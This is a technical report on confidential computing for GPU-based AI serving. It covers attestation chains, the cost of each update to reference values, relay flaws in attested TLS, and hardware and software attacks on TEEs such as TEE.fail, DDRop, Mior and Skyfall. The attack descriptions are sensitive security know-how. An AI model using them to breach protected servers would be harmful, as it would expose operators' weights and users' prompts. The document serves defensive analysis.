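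The May 2026 draft also assumes that the hardware stays the same after the check. If the owner attaches another GPU later, the old result no longer describes the machine. A bigger limitation is that the draft assumes GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. When a large model is split across eight GPUs, they have to share data this way, so the draft does not yet cover some of the machines that most need a combined check.

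### Five outside services

A check through Intel's Trust Authority can involve five services run by Intel and NVIDIA:

| Service | What it does | Needed if the company runs its own verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Provisioning Certification Service | Supplies certificates and security status for the CPU | Yes |
| Intel Trust Authority | Checks the CPU and combines the results | No |
| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | Checks the GPU reports | No |
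| NVIDIA Reference Integrity Manifest service | Supplies reference values | Yes |
| NVIDIA certificate status service | Reports revoked certificates | Yes |

If NVIDIA's attestation service is down, Intel's service returns an error and issues no result for the CPU either. The random number can also expire during a long delay, so the check has to start again. Intel recommends that customers get an access key from NVIDIA, because NVIDIA does not guarantee availability without one.

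Intel can check GPU reports with a local program instead, but that program still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation answers. A server that already has its decryption key should keep running during an outage, but the company could be unable to restart it or add new servers, which might be a serious problem during a surge in demand.

Storing information in advance reduces this dependence. Meta downloads NVIDIA's reference values beforehand, and the server's host passes them to the virtual machine at startup. WhatsApp includes AMD's root key, a revocation list and minimum firmware versions, so a phone can check the CPU without contacting AMD. However, a stored revocation list does not include certificates revoked since its last update.

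NVIDIA recommends its online services, and titles one document *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The services keep reference values away from a server that an attacker may control. NVIDIA also learns about its customers through them, because it collects IP addresses and the GPUs' unique identities. A company that wants to hide where it runs its models may prefer to do more of the check itself.

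### Settings that escape measurement

Measurements cover only what the designers chose to include. The security company Trail of Bits audited Private Processing before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two cases in which an attacker could have changed the system's behaviour without changing its measurements.

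In the first case, the virtual machine loaded a configuration file after taking its measurements. The file could set environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. One of these, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load chosen code into a program. A malicious Meta employee could have used it to add code that copied every message to another server, without changing the attestation report. Meta now restricts the characters in these variables and rejects dangerous ones.

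The second case involved ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables to a virtual machine, and Meta's system did not measure them. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device that needed access to private memory, and the operating system would have granted that access. Meta wrote a new bootloader that verifies the tables.

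The auditors also found that, when checking for security updates, the system trusted the version number reported by the CPU's firmware, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version. Meta now takes the version from a certificate signed by AMD. Before launch, the company fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly, and left eight lower-severity ones unfixed.

All of these examples concern the CPU's side of the system, so a service without GPUs could have the same flaws. These flaws can still defeat the GPU check, because code injected into the virtual machine could read data before it reaches the GPU or skip the check.

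Software that starts later causes a related problem. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the company's confidential virtual machines run many separate applications, but the launch measurements cover only the shared system underneath. Two applications on the same machine therefore produce the same attestation. If a key server relied on the attestation alone, either application could obtain the other's keys.

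Schambach and colleagues solve this with a second check. Their key server first checks the virtual machine and its GPUs. A trusted part of the virtual machine's operating system then measures the application, and the key server releases the decryption keys only if that measurement also passes. In their tests, however, Trustee did not recognise every measurement in the H200's report. The researchers skipped the unknown ones, so those went unchecked even if the GPU reported them correctly.

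### A valid report from the wrong machine

The user also needs to know that the report describes the machine at the other end of the connection. Most internet services encrypt connections with TLS. During the opening exchange of messages, called the handshake, the server presents a certificate that ties it to a name, such as a bank's web address. Many confidential services use attested TLS, which adds an attestation report to the handshake.

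Some versions replace the ordinary certificate with the report. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, show that an attacker can then divert the user to a different server, because the user can check what software the server runs but not whose server it is.

In a second project, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, to analyse seven ways of tying a report to a TLS connection. The methods use random numbers from the user, the server's public key and a value computed from the first message of the handshake, alone or in combination. Their paper, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, found that none of the seven prevented relay attacks.

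The simplest attack works when the report contains only the user's random number. The user connects to the attacker's server and sends the number. The attacker forwards it to a genuine TEE, receives a valid report and passes it back to the user. The user accepts the report and sends a prompt, which the attacker can read.

Including the server's public key makes the attack harder, because the attacker also needs the matching private key. But an attacker who extracts that key can impersonate the TEE, even though the report is genuine.

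The problem arises because the two sides finish agreeing on the key for the user's data only at the end of the handshake, so a report sent earlier cannot be tied to that key. Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake and including in it a value derived from the finished connection. Suppose this value is 381 for the user's connection to the attacker and 746 for the attacker's connection to the TEE. The user expects 381 but the TEE's report contains 746, so the user rejects it.

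NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* describes a flaw in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system. An attacker must first extract a temporary private key, for example through physical access or a side channel, so attackers cannot easily exploit the flaw over the internet. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives it a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and rates the attack as highly complex.

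Cocos AI's developers accepted the finding. In their March 2026 advisory, reproduced in the NVD record, they call the weakness architectural and offer no patch. They recommend keeping firmware current, checking every field in the report and, where possible, having both sides present ordinary certificates as well. In *TLS and TEEs*, the developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina discuss the limits of their design and how they could change it.

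SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast as affected too. Sardar and colleagues classify Meta's system as using only a random number from the TLS handshake. Meta had added that number to fix another problem found by Trail of Bits, which let an attacker who broke into a TEE once reuse its report and keys indefinitely. Trail of Bits recommends the stronger method of using a value derived from the handshake's messages.

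Meta's October 2026 description differs from the researchers' classification. Meta says the report also covers a public key that the TEE creates for each request, so an attacker would have to extract the private key. Meta also keeps a public log of the processors it has authorised, which should help a phone reject genuine AMD chips outside Meta's data centres. But the report still arrives during the handshake, so the weakness that Sardar and colleagues identified remains.

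In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Steve Van Lare (2026) of Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, objects to headlines saying that the flaw breaks confidential computing. He points out that the chips still sign valid reports and that the fault lies in how some services use them. He proposes giving a secret to each TEE that passes attestation and using that secret to set up the connection, which would stop an attacker who can only forward messages. But an attacker who can extract a private key from a TEE could probably extract the shared secret too, so his claim that diversion would become impossible is too strong.

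Researchers have proposed other fixes. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which holds back outgoing data until it has verified that the current connection's key came from the TEE. It works without changes to applications or certificates. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a way to prove which organisation a machine belongs to, so that a user can refuse machines where an attacker might have physical access. Sardar (2026) lists five further vulnerabilities under confidential disclosure, three with severity scores of 9.1, so more flaws may become public soon.

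### Compared with a CPU alone

Attested TLS can fail in the same way with or without GPUs. The extra work for a GPU server comes from the number of chips and from NVIDIA's separate system of certificates and reference values. For a company that runs its own verifier, the totals are:

| What the check involves | Intel CPU alone | Intel CPU and eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | 1 | 9 |
| Certificates for the chips | 3 | 43 |
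| Measurements | 6 | Up to 518 |
| Signed files of GPU reference values | 0 | 2 |
| Outside services | 1 | 3 |

The 43 certificates are three for the CPU plus five for each GPU, and the 518 measurements are six for the CPU plus 64 for each GPU. These totals overstate the difference in effort, because a program repeats the same steps for each GPU. Identical GPUs should also have some certificates in common. Protected PCIe mode adds certificates and measurements for the four NVLink switches. The IETF, which develops internet standards, notes on its wiki that NVIDIA publishes separate reference files for switches and network cards.

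A company can skip most of these results because Intel's sample report for a GPU includes a single overall answer as well as 23 true-or-false answers, or 184 for eight GPUs. But CENSUS advises customers to check the measurements themselves rather than rely only on an attestation service's verdict.

That advice is easier to follow for a CPU. CENSUS rebuilt the startup software for its virtual machine and matched at least one of the startup measurements exactly. It also used a tool from Google to reproduce the measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents, although part of the firmware remained opaque. NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed, so customers can confirm that a measurement matches the value NVIDIA signed, but they cannot rebuild the firmware to find out what that value represents.

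## Why does each update make attestation cost money again?

A reference value matches only one exact version of a component, so every update needs a new reference value. The operator also has to test the new version and restart its machines.

### One driver update

A company that runs confidential virtual machines on servers with eight H100s may have little choice but to install NVIDIA's driver 580. The driver's release notes list rare faults that made earlier versions stop responding and that only an update can fix.

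The driver contains firmware for the GPU's system processor, so installing it changes the GPU's measurements. NVIDIA generates new reference values whenever it builds a driver or a VBIOS (the GPU's startup firmware). According to NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, the company then publishes a signed file with the name of the GPU product, the driver version and a list of hashes. A driver that supports both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs needs a separate file for each.

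The company next looks up its hardware in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which lists the supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and confidential mode. Driver 580 does not start on some Hopper GPUs if their VBIOS is older than version 96.00.68.00. Servers with those GPUs need a VBIOS update before the driver update, and the new VBIOS has its own measurements and reference file.

The company must also rebuild its virtual machine's image to include the new driver. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that the GPU still passed attestation with a modified driver. A reply explained that the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted connection to the GPU. The CPU's measurements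 therefore have to cover the driver, so each new driver changes them.

To install the update, the company moves users' requests to other servers, shuts down the virtual machine, updates the VBIOS and starts the new image. The CPU and all eight GPUs then go through attestation again before the key server releases the model's key. In CENSUS's tests on Google Cloud, setting up a confidential virtual machine with an H100 took about 20 minutes, including installing the drivers.

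| Item | After the driver update | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Driver reference file | New file for each GPU product | NVIDIA |
| VBIOS reference file | New only if the VBIOS changes too | NVIDIA |
| Measurement of the virtual machine | New | The company |
| Reference values for the CPU's firmware | Unchanged | Nobody |
| List of accepted versions | Add the new version, later remove the old | Everyone who runs a verifier |

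An update can also change the GPU's signing key, which Gu and colleagues found depends partly on firmware measurements. If the measured firmware changes, every updated GPU gets a new key that nobody has certified.

The key is designed to change with each firmware update. If it stayed the same, an attacker who stole it through a flaw in the old firmware could use it to sign reports that appeared to come from the fixed version.

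The GPU certifies the new key itself by signing a new attestation certificate with its permanent identity key, which NVIDIA certified at the factory. NVIDIA therefore does not have to certify each GPU again, and the other four certificates in the chain stay the same.

### From 14 values to 120 combinations

An operator usually has several versions of each component in service at once. The table compares a server that has only a CPU with one that also has GPUs, counting one reference value for each version:

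| | CPU only | CPU and GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware versions | – | 3 |
| GPU driver versions | – | 4 |
| CPU firmware versions | 2 | 2 |
| Application images | 5 | 5 |
| Reference values | 2 + 5 = 7 | 3 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 14 |
| Possible combinations | 2 × 5 = 10 | 3 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 120 |

The GPUs double the number of reference values but multiply the number of combinations by 12. One more driver adds one reference value and 30 combinations (3 × 1 × 2 × 5). One more application image adds 24 combinations on the GPU server and 2 on the server without GPUs.

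The count of 14 applies when the operator measures each application separately from the driver. If each application image includes the driver, the operator has to rebuild all five images for a new driver. The update then adds six reference values instead of one, but still creates 30 new combinations.

Testing all 120 combinations would be unreasonable, and NVIDIA supports only those in its matrix. An operator might instead approve six complete sets of versions and test only those. The verifier then has to check that all the versions belong to the same approved set. If it only compares each measurement with a list of 14 accepted values, it will accept all 120 combinations, including untested ones.

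NVIDIA warns that version 1.6.0 of the firmware for its eight-GPU Hopper boards can make a GPU disappear during startup in Protected PCIe mode, and recommends version 1.7.0. Operators who use confidential mode cannot go back to version 1.7.1 or earlier after installing 1.8.0. Blocking downgrades can stop an attacker from reinstalling flawed firmware, but it requires operators to find any problems before they update.

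### How often the parts change

In 2025, Intel and NVIDIA each published batches of security fixes about once a quarter, while vLLM released a new version every few weeks. NVIDIA introduced driver branch 580 in August 2025, and Asad and Grunseid were testing driver 595 by June 2026. Each branch also has smaller releases, and branch 550 had at least four (550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.127.05).

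Customers don't all move to a new branch at the same time. NVIDIA specifies driver 580.159.03 for version 7.5 of its AI Enterprise software and driver 595.71.05 for version 8.1. A verifier that serves customers on both versions needs reference values for both drivers.

A made-up schedule based on these rough rates shows how much the GPU adds:

| Updates in a year | CPU only | CPU and GPUs |
|---|---|---|
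| CPU firmware | 4 | 4 |
| GPU driver | – | 4 |
| VBIOS | – | 2 |
| Serving software | 26 | 26 |
| Total | 30 | 36 |

The GPU server has only 20% more updates than the CPU server, because the serving software changes most often and runs on both. The GPU adds more to the cost of testing than to the number of updates, because each new version of the serving software has to work with more combinations of firmware and drivers.

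A few updates are needed because of hardware repairs. NVIDIA can keep Hopper GPUs with faulty memory in service by setting fuses on the chip that permanently disable the bad memory channels. NVIDIA explains in an advisory that this changes the GPU's measurements, and that drivers older than 550.127.05 do not recognise the new ones. A repaired GPU could therefore fail attestation even though nobody had attacked it. Fixing this required a newer driver, which meant repeating the whole update process.

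The verification services change too. In August 2025, NVIDIA changed how programs log in to its certificate status service. The new method was incompatible with older software, and customers who used NVIDIA's nvTrust tools needed version 2.6.2 or later.

### Closing the old version after a flaw

An update does not fully fix a security flaw until verifiers reject the old version. Suppose an attacker uses the flaw to steal the attestation key that a GPU derives under the old firmware. The update gives that GPU a new key, but the stolen key can still sign convincing reports for the old version. Any user whose verifier accepts that version remains at risk, even if the company has updated all its own servers.

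Gloria Z argues that users should treat old versions as insecure as soon as a fix is available. This is the safest rule, but it can interrupt service. A company with 1,000 servers that can restart 100 a day needs ten days to update them all. If its users reject the old version at the end of the first day, 900 servers become unusable. If they wait until the end of the tenth day, the attacker has ten days to use the stolen key.

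Verifiers can check version numbers instead of keeping a long list of hashes. Makers give firmware a security version number, which they raise when a release fixes a flaw that matters for attestation. A verifier can require, say, security version 7 or higher. Intel publishes signed information about which versions are current, and its Trust Authority service includes a CPU's status in its results. NVIDIA's results include the driver and VBIOS versions as text, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, so a user can also set a minimum for those.

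Requiring a minimum version saves work, but it automatically accepts all later releases, including ones the user has never examined. It also depends on the reported version being correct, and Meta's auditors pointed out that compromised firmware can report a false one. AMD addresses this by deriving a CPU's signing key partly from its firmware versions and listing those versions in the key's certificate.

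NVIDIA can also withdraw approval of an old driver or VBIOS by revoking the certificate behind its reference file. One possible status for a file in NVIDIA's compatibility matrix is "CERTHOLD". Under the usual rules for certificates, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can later lift, so users have to decide whether to stop work in the meantime. If the certificate for the GPU itself is revoked, which is more serious, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to stop using the device or software and get a replacement.

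### Certificates that survive an update

NVIDIA's GPUs avoid a trip back to the certificate authority because a permanent key vouches for the changing one. ITX, the experimental TEE for Graphcore's IPU, shows in more detail how such layers work. Its security chip has three keys:

| Key | What the chip derives it from | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Card identity key | The chip's secret | Never |
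| Platform key | The secret and the second bootloader's measurement | When the bootloader changes |
| Attestation key | The same inputs and the main firmware's measurement | When either changes |

In this design, Graphcore certifies the first two keys at the factory. Updating the bootloader gives the card a new platform key, which the factory certificate does not cover. Vaswani and colleagues explain that certifying the new key would be difficult because Graphcore has no copy of the chip's secret and so cannot work out the key itself. It would have to collect a certificate request from every card in a cloud company's data centres and confirm that each request came from a genuine card.

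ITX avoids this by having the card identity key sign the new platform key. Graphcore then issues one certificate that lists the new bootloader's measurement and applies to every card. A user checks three things:

1. Graphcore's original certificate shows that the card identity key belongs to a genuine card.
2. The card's signature shows that the new platform key belongs to the same card.
3. The update certificate shows that Graphcore approved the bootloader that the card reports.

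A cloud company with 10,000 cards therefore needs one new certificate instead of 10,000. Updating the main firmware is even simpler, because the unchanged platform key signs the new attestation key. In both cases, users still need to know which firmware measurements to accept.

The scheme has a weakness because the bootloader handles the card identity key. A malicious bootloader could use it to certify a platform key under another version's measurement. The card runs only bootloaders that Graphcore has signed, but a signed version might have a flaw that lets an attacker take control of it. Vaswani and colleagues propose a stronger design in which the chip's permanent startup code creates both keys and never gives the bootloader the card identity key. This design would put more complicated code in the only part of the firmware that nobody can update, and the prototype doesn't include it.

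NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes similar layers in BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. One certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and the next contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards.

Intel instead keeps a copy of one of each CPU's root keys in a secure store, so it can issue certificates for new firmware levels without collecting anything from the servers. This leaves operators with less to do, but anyone who broke into the store could endanger many CPUs at once, a risk Graphcore's design avoids because it has no such store.

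Layered certificates remove most of the work of recertifying devices after an update, but they don't reduce testing, restarts, or the time users take to decide whether to trust the new version.

### Checking what a new version contains

Reproducible builds let users connect a new reference value to source code they can read. The developer fixes the version of every compiler, library and build script, so that anyone who compiles the source code gets the same file and therefore the same hash. CENSUS rebuilt the Intel enclave that signs TDX reports this way, and its copy matched Intel's. A small component that seldom changes costs little to keep checking. Intel shipped the same enclave with three successive releases of its software, so one rebuild covered all three.

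CENSUS could not reproduce the build of the TDX module, because as of April 2025 Intel offered no way to do so. NVIDIA's GPU firmware cannot be reproduced either, because it is closed. Gloria Z notes that most software still does not build reproducibly, because small differences between machines change the result. Gloria Z expects AI serving software to be especially difficult, because it is complex and often closed.

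A common substitute for a reproducible build is a trusted builder, such as GitHub's automated build service. It compiles the code and signs a statement linking the result to the source. This takes less effort, but users have to trust the builder.

Companies can also record every release in a public log that nobody can secretly edit. Users' software then accepts a server only if its measurement appears in the log. This stops a company from quietly giving one user a special version that copies prompts, because that version would either be missing from the log or be visible to everyone. But a log does not show that a release is safe. Old releases with known flaws remain in it, so users need a separate rule for rejecting them.

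Agar explains in *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* that the GPU service Chutes already publishes its source code and the exact measurements it accepts for each hardware configuration. At the time, Chutes had not finished making its builds reproducible, so users could not confirm that the published code produced those measurements.

### Upgrading a machine that nobody can log in to

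Chutes runs its service on hardware owned by many independent operators and keeps those operators out of the confidential virtual machines. This makes upgrading harder, because nobody can log in to repair a failed upgrade.

Each virtual machine has an encrypted disk and gets the password only after attestation shows the expected startup measurements. Chutes therefore has to add an upgraded machine's new measurements to its accepted list before the machine starts, or the machine cannot open its disk.

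In the first design, an upgrade replaced the main disk and erased the records that the machine used to manage its applications. Agar moved those records to a second encrypted disk. Software left on that disk could then be older than the new image required, so a program now compares the versions at every start and upgrades anything out of date. Each step can be repeated safely if the machine restarts halfway through.

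A service without GPUs would need much the same upgrade system. The GPUs add the need to test it on every hardware layout.

### When the chip generation changes

A new generation of GPUs comes with new reference files and can also change how the protection works. Gu and colleagues' analysis of NVIDIA's driver suggests that, from Blackwell onwards, SEC2 can start the system processor, a job the Foundation Security Processor does on Hopper. They think NVIDIA is probably moving early security functions into SEC2.

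A customer who relies on NVIDIA's signed reference values may barely notice such a change. Someone who has studied how a Hopper GPU starts and wants the same confidence in Blackwell has to repeat much of that work. Unlike a driver update, this happens only once per generation.

Operators also have to adapt their software. Agar found that eight-GPU Hopper and Blackwell servers present their NVLink switches to the host in very different ways. Chutes built a single image that detects the hardware at startup and configures itself. This was harder to develop than a separate image for each layout, but easier to distribute.

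The older generation still needs updates while it is in use. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, for example, arrived after the GPUs were on sale and required a newer VBIOS, driver 570 and CUDA 12.8. A company with both generations has to maintain reference values for each.

### How much of the cost comes from the GPU?

NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on a protected CPU, so the operator of a GPU server has to pay for updates to both the CPU and the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of flaws in the CPU technologies SEV-SNP and TDX, and say that protecting against such flaws requires prompt firmware updates.

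Much of the work of an update would be needed even without attestation, because an ordinary GPU server also needs new drivers, compatibility tests and restarts. Attestation adds new reference values, published measurements and changes to every verifier, and it leaves the operator less free to delay or reverse an update. Only this extra work counts toward the cost of maintaining a TEE.

Automation makes part of this work very cheap. NVIDIA creates reference values during its normal build process, and its software downloads the right files during attestation. For large or isolated sites, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers Trust Outpost, which stores reference values and revocation data locally. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. Once this is set up, checking one more server costs almost nothing.

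Automation does not always work. When CENSUS tried Intel's combined check of a CPU and GPU on Google Cloud in April 2025, compatibility problems kept it from running, and the researchers had to link the two checks themselves. Someone must also decide whether a new release deserves trust, which automation cannot do. A verifier that accepts whatever NVIDIA signs costs little to run because its operator leaves that decision to NVIDIA.

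Restarts cost more on GPU servers because the hardware is more expensive. Using invented prices, if a GPU server rents for $24 an hour and a CPU server for $2, 20 minutes out of service costs $8 for the GPU server and about 67 cents for the CPU server. With 1,000 servers of each type and four updates a year, the annual cost is $32,000 for the GPU servers and about $2,700 for the CPU servers. But the GPU server probably earns more per hour, so the loss may be no larger as a share of revenue. Operators can reduce the cost by combining several updates in one restart.

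Published figures on labour are scarce and do not isolate the cost of updates. Agar spent nine months building Chutes' system, which includes much more than attestation. NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute as a new service, not reviewing later releases. Neither figure shows how many hours an operator spends on a GPU driver update, or how many of those hours attestation adds.

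## How well does the protection withstand attack?

As of early December 2026, no researcher appears to have published an attack that takes keys, weights or prompts directly from a GPU protected by NVIDIA's confidential mode. But researchers have repeatedly broken the CPU protection that the mode depends on, and one team then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work with no protection. The published record is also incomplete. NVIDIA releases security fixes about once a quarter, and some of the flaws they fix may have affected the mode.

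### Why breaking the CPU is enough

The confidential virtual machine holds a customer's weights and prompts before they go to the GPU. It also runs NVIDIA's driver, which keeps the keys for the encrypted connection and controls the GPU's configuration. Gu and colleagues therefore warn that any compromise of the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection.

An attacker who can read the virtual machine's memory can copy each prompt before CUDA encrypts it, or take the copy-engine keys and decrypt the traffic in the staging buffer. The GPU keeps working normally and still passes attestation because its firmware has not changed.

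An attacker can also forge the CPU's attestation report. If a company's key server accepts the forgery, the attacker gets the key to the model's weights and can decrypt all of them without using a GPU.

The dependence is weaker in the other direction. As long as data passes through staging buffers, a flaw in the GPU could expose data in the GPU's memory but not the rest of the virtual machine.

### Attacks that need physical access

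Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed the TEE.fail attack in October 2025. The attacker controls the server's software and connects a device between the CPU and its memory to observe the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues say in *Poster*, a conference summary of TEE.fail, that a hobbyist can build the equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts.

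On Intel servers, the researchers extracted a key used to certify a machine's attestation reports, which let them sign SGX or TDX reports for any software on any computer. Intel's checks rated the compromised machine "UpToDate", so even a careful customer would have had no reason to reject it. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, the researchers extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, did not help because the attacker read the encrypted data from the wires instead.

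The researchers also took a genuine NVIDIA GPU attestation report from one computer and presented it as if it came from another. Two applications built with Phala's dstack toolkit, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation this way while running without any TEE.

The researchers did not need to extract a GPU's key or forge a GPU's report. A forged CPU report hides the fact that the software that should reject GPU reports from other servers is missing. The GPU's report then shows only that a genuine protected GPU exists somewhere. The diversion flaw that SC Media reported has a similar result, but it lies in the connection, not the chips.

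In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and says the research does not change its view that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

Chuang and colleagues point out that some blockchain networks let anyone join with a valid attestation report, wherever the machine is. The operator of such a machine can open it at any time, so these networks most need protection against physical attacks, which chip makers exclude from their threat models. Customers of large cloud companies are less exposed because guards and locked doors keep most attackers away from the servers.

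The DDRop attack, disclosed in September 2026, needs less equipment and does more damage. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts costing $159 for one device, excluding labour and development. The attacker needs one short visit to install the device and can do the rest through software.

TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, whereas DDRop interferes with it so that the processor accepts old data as current. The tree of counters in the original SGX would have detected the old data. The researchers showed that the attack affects TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX.

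The most serious results were on TDX. The researchers read another virtual machine's memory and switched it into a debugging mode, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of an approved one, so that Intel's hardware signed a false report. Reading another customer's memory worked only in TDX's default mode, and a stronger optional mode blocks it, but the attacker can still forge the report.

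The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that earlier attacks that altered memory traffic worked only on servers with the older DDR4 memory. One of these, Battering RAM, was disclosed in 2025. KU Leuven, where some of its developers work, says it was built for less than 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel, AMD and Arm all told the developers that physical attacks were out of scope.

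The DDRop team informed Intel and AMD before publishing. After a warning from the security company Fortanix, Intel had already said that its memory encryption does not protect against attacks that replay old memory contents. De Meulemeester and colleagues do not describe testing the attack with a GPU, but a forged TDX report should allow the same substitution that TEE.fail did.

These prices undermine the Confidential Computing Consortium's goal of making attacks by the owner uneconomic. Anyone who wants to steal a valuable model can easily afford a device that costs $159, or even $1,000, so the main obstacle is getting into the data centre.

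### Attacks through software alone

Locked doors do not stop a cloud company's own administrators, who control the software on its servers.

In November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Mior, an attack that breaks AMD's SEV-SNP. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the server's startup firmware), and the server must contain a device such as a graphics card. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) notes that AMD's threat model explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted, so AMD cannot declare the attack out of scope as it does physical attacks.

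Mior leaves part of the Reverse Map Table, SEV-SNP's record of who owns each page of memory, without its usual protection. The researchers could then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious virtual machine report the measurement of a harmless one. Ciphertext hiding prevented neither result.

The team tested a single processor, the Zen 5-based EPYC 9135. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may be vulnerable too but couldn't test them because they had no such machine with a BIOS they could change. AMD lists a fix to its SEV firmware dated August 12 and planned to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December.

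Mior came after Fabricked, a similar attack that the same group disclosed in April 2026. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde also read and changed protected memory and forged attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack had a 100% success rate without physical access.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes what appears to be the Fabricked flaw, rates its severity at 5.9 out of 10 and offers fixes through BIOS updates. The rating looks too low because it includes harm to the integrity of a customer's system but none to confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues could read the memory as well as change it.

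Both attacks exploit the Infinity Fabric, which connects the parts of an AMD processor. Large processors now consist of several pieces of silicon, so this connection has to be fast and flexible. On XCA, its site about these attacks, the ETH Zurich group attributes them to the gap between a design made for performance and what security requires. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* summarises another report, in which a malicious hypervisor makes AMD's security processor read outdated data. The Mior team says the flaw it found is unrelated to Fabricked and to the fix for it, so AMD may have to keep repairing this part of the chip one flaw at a time.

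Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google disclosed Skyfall in the same week as Mior. The attack requires only control of the hypervisor and leaks data that a confidential virtual machine leaves behind in the processor's cache. The researchers recovered the contents of a virtual machine's registers and a disk-encryption key, though they had altered the test machine to pause while the key was in a register. They say a real attacker could use a known technique to wait for the same moment. According to *SKYFALL*, the attack also exposes the processor's own protected code and data. AMD released a microcode fix in August and planned to send platform firmware to server makers in November.

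Intel's TDX has also had software flaws, and Gu and colleagues cite four studies of them, published between 2023 and 2026. A customer therefore cannot avoid the problem by choosing one CPU maker over the other. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack uses the company's own CPUs, which were not tested against these attacks, so its resistance is unknown.

### Attacks on GPU hardware

In August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto disclosed GPUThor, which attacks GPUs directly, but they did not target confidential mode. They tested four workstation cards, the RTX A6000, A5000, A4500 and A4000, which are from the generation before Hopper and lack that mode. These cards also use GDDR6 memory on the circuit board, whereas an H100 has high-bandwidth memory inside its package.

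The attack is a form of Rowhammer, in which a program repeatedly accesses memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip. The attacker only has to run ordinary CUDA code on the card. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports up to 377,552 flipped bits per gigabyte with error correction turned off, compared with 16 in the same team's first attack a year earlier.

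After that first attack, NVIDIA advised customers to turn error correction on. GPUThor partly defeats this defence. In a day of testing on an RTX A6000 with error correction, the researchers caused 11 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that corrupted data silently. Each detected error stopped all work on the card until a reset. The researchers also took full control of the host computer from a program on the GPU.

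None of this shows that a similar attack would work on an H100. In confidential mode one customer has the whole GPU, so an attacker would first have to run code inside that customer's virtual machine. The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition is a more interesting case because it supports confidential mode and its memory chips are also outside the package. But it was not among the four cards, and it uses a newer type of memory.

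Other researchers have found leaks between customers who share hardware. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that a customer with one GPU can learn about a language model running on another GPU in the same server. By timing access to their own memory, they estimated the length of the model's answers with a correlation of 0.99 and, for some models, detected refusals with up to 95.5% accuracy.

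The method failed on about a third of new runs, and one production setup with irregular traffic leaked too little to be useful. Song and colleagues did not test confidential mode, but the leak might persist there because encryption hides the contents of memory traffic but not its timing.

*PAGE404* (2026) reports leaks between customers who share one GPU on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, which closely combines a CPU and a GPU. The attacks cross the partitions that are supposed to separate those customers. Assigning the whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine avoids this risk, but the provider then cannot divide the GPU among several small jobs.

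### What each kind of flaw costs owners

Whether an update can fix a flaw and whether the maker considers it in scope are separate matters:

| Flaw | Can an update fix it? | Maker's position |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked, Mior and Skyfall | Yes | AMD is issuing fixes |
| Physical attack on AMD's SEV firmware | Yes | Out of scope, but AMD issued a fix |
| TEE.fail | No | Out of scope |
| DDRop | Probably not fully, because the hardware does not check that data is current | Physical attacks are out of scope |
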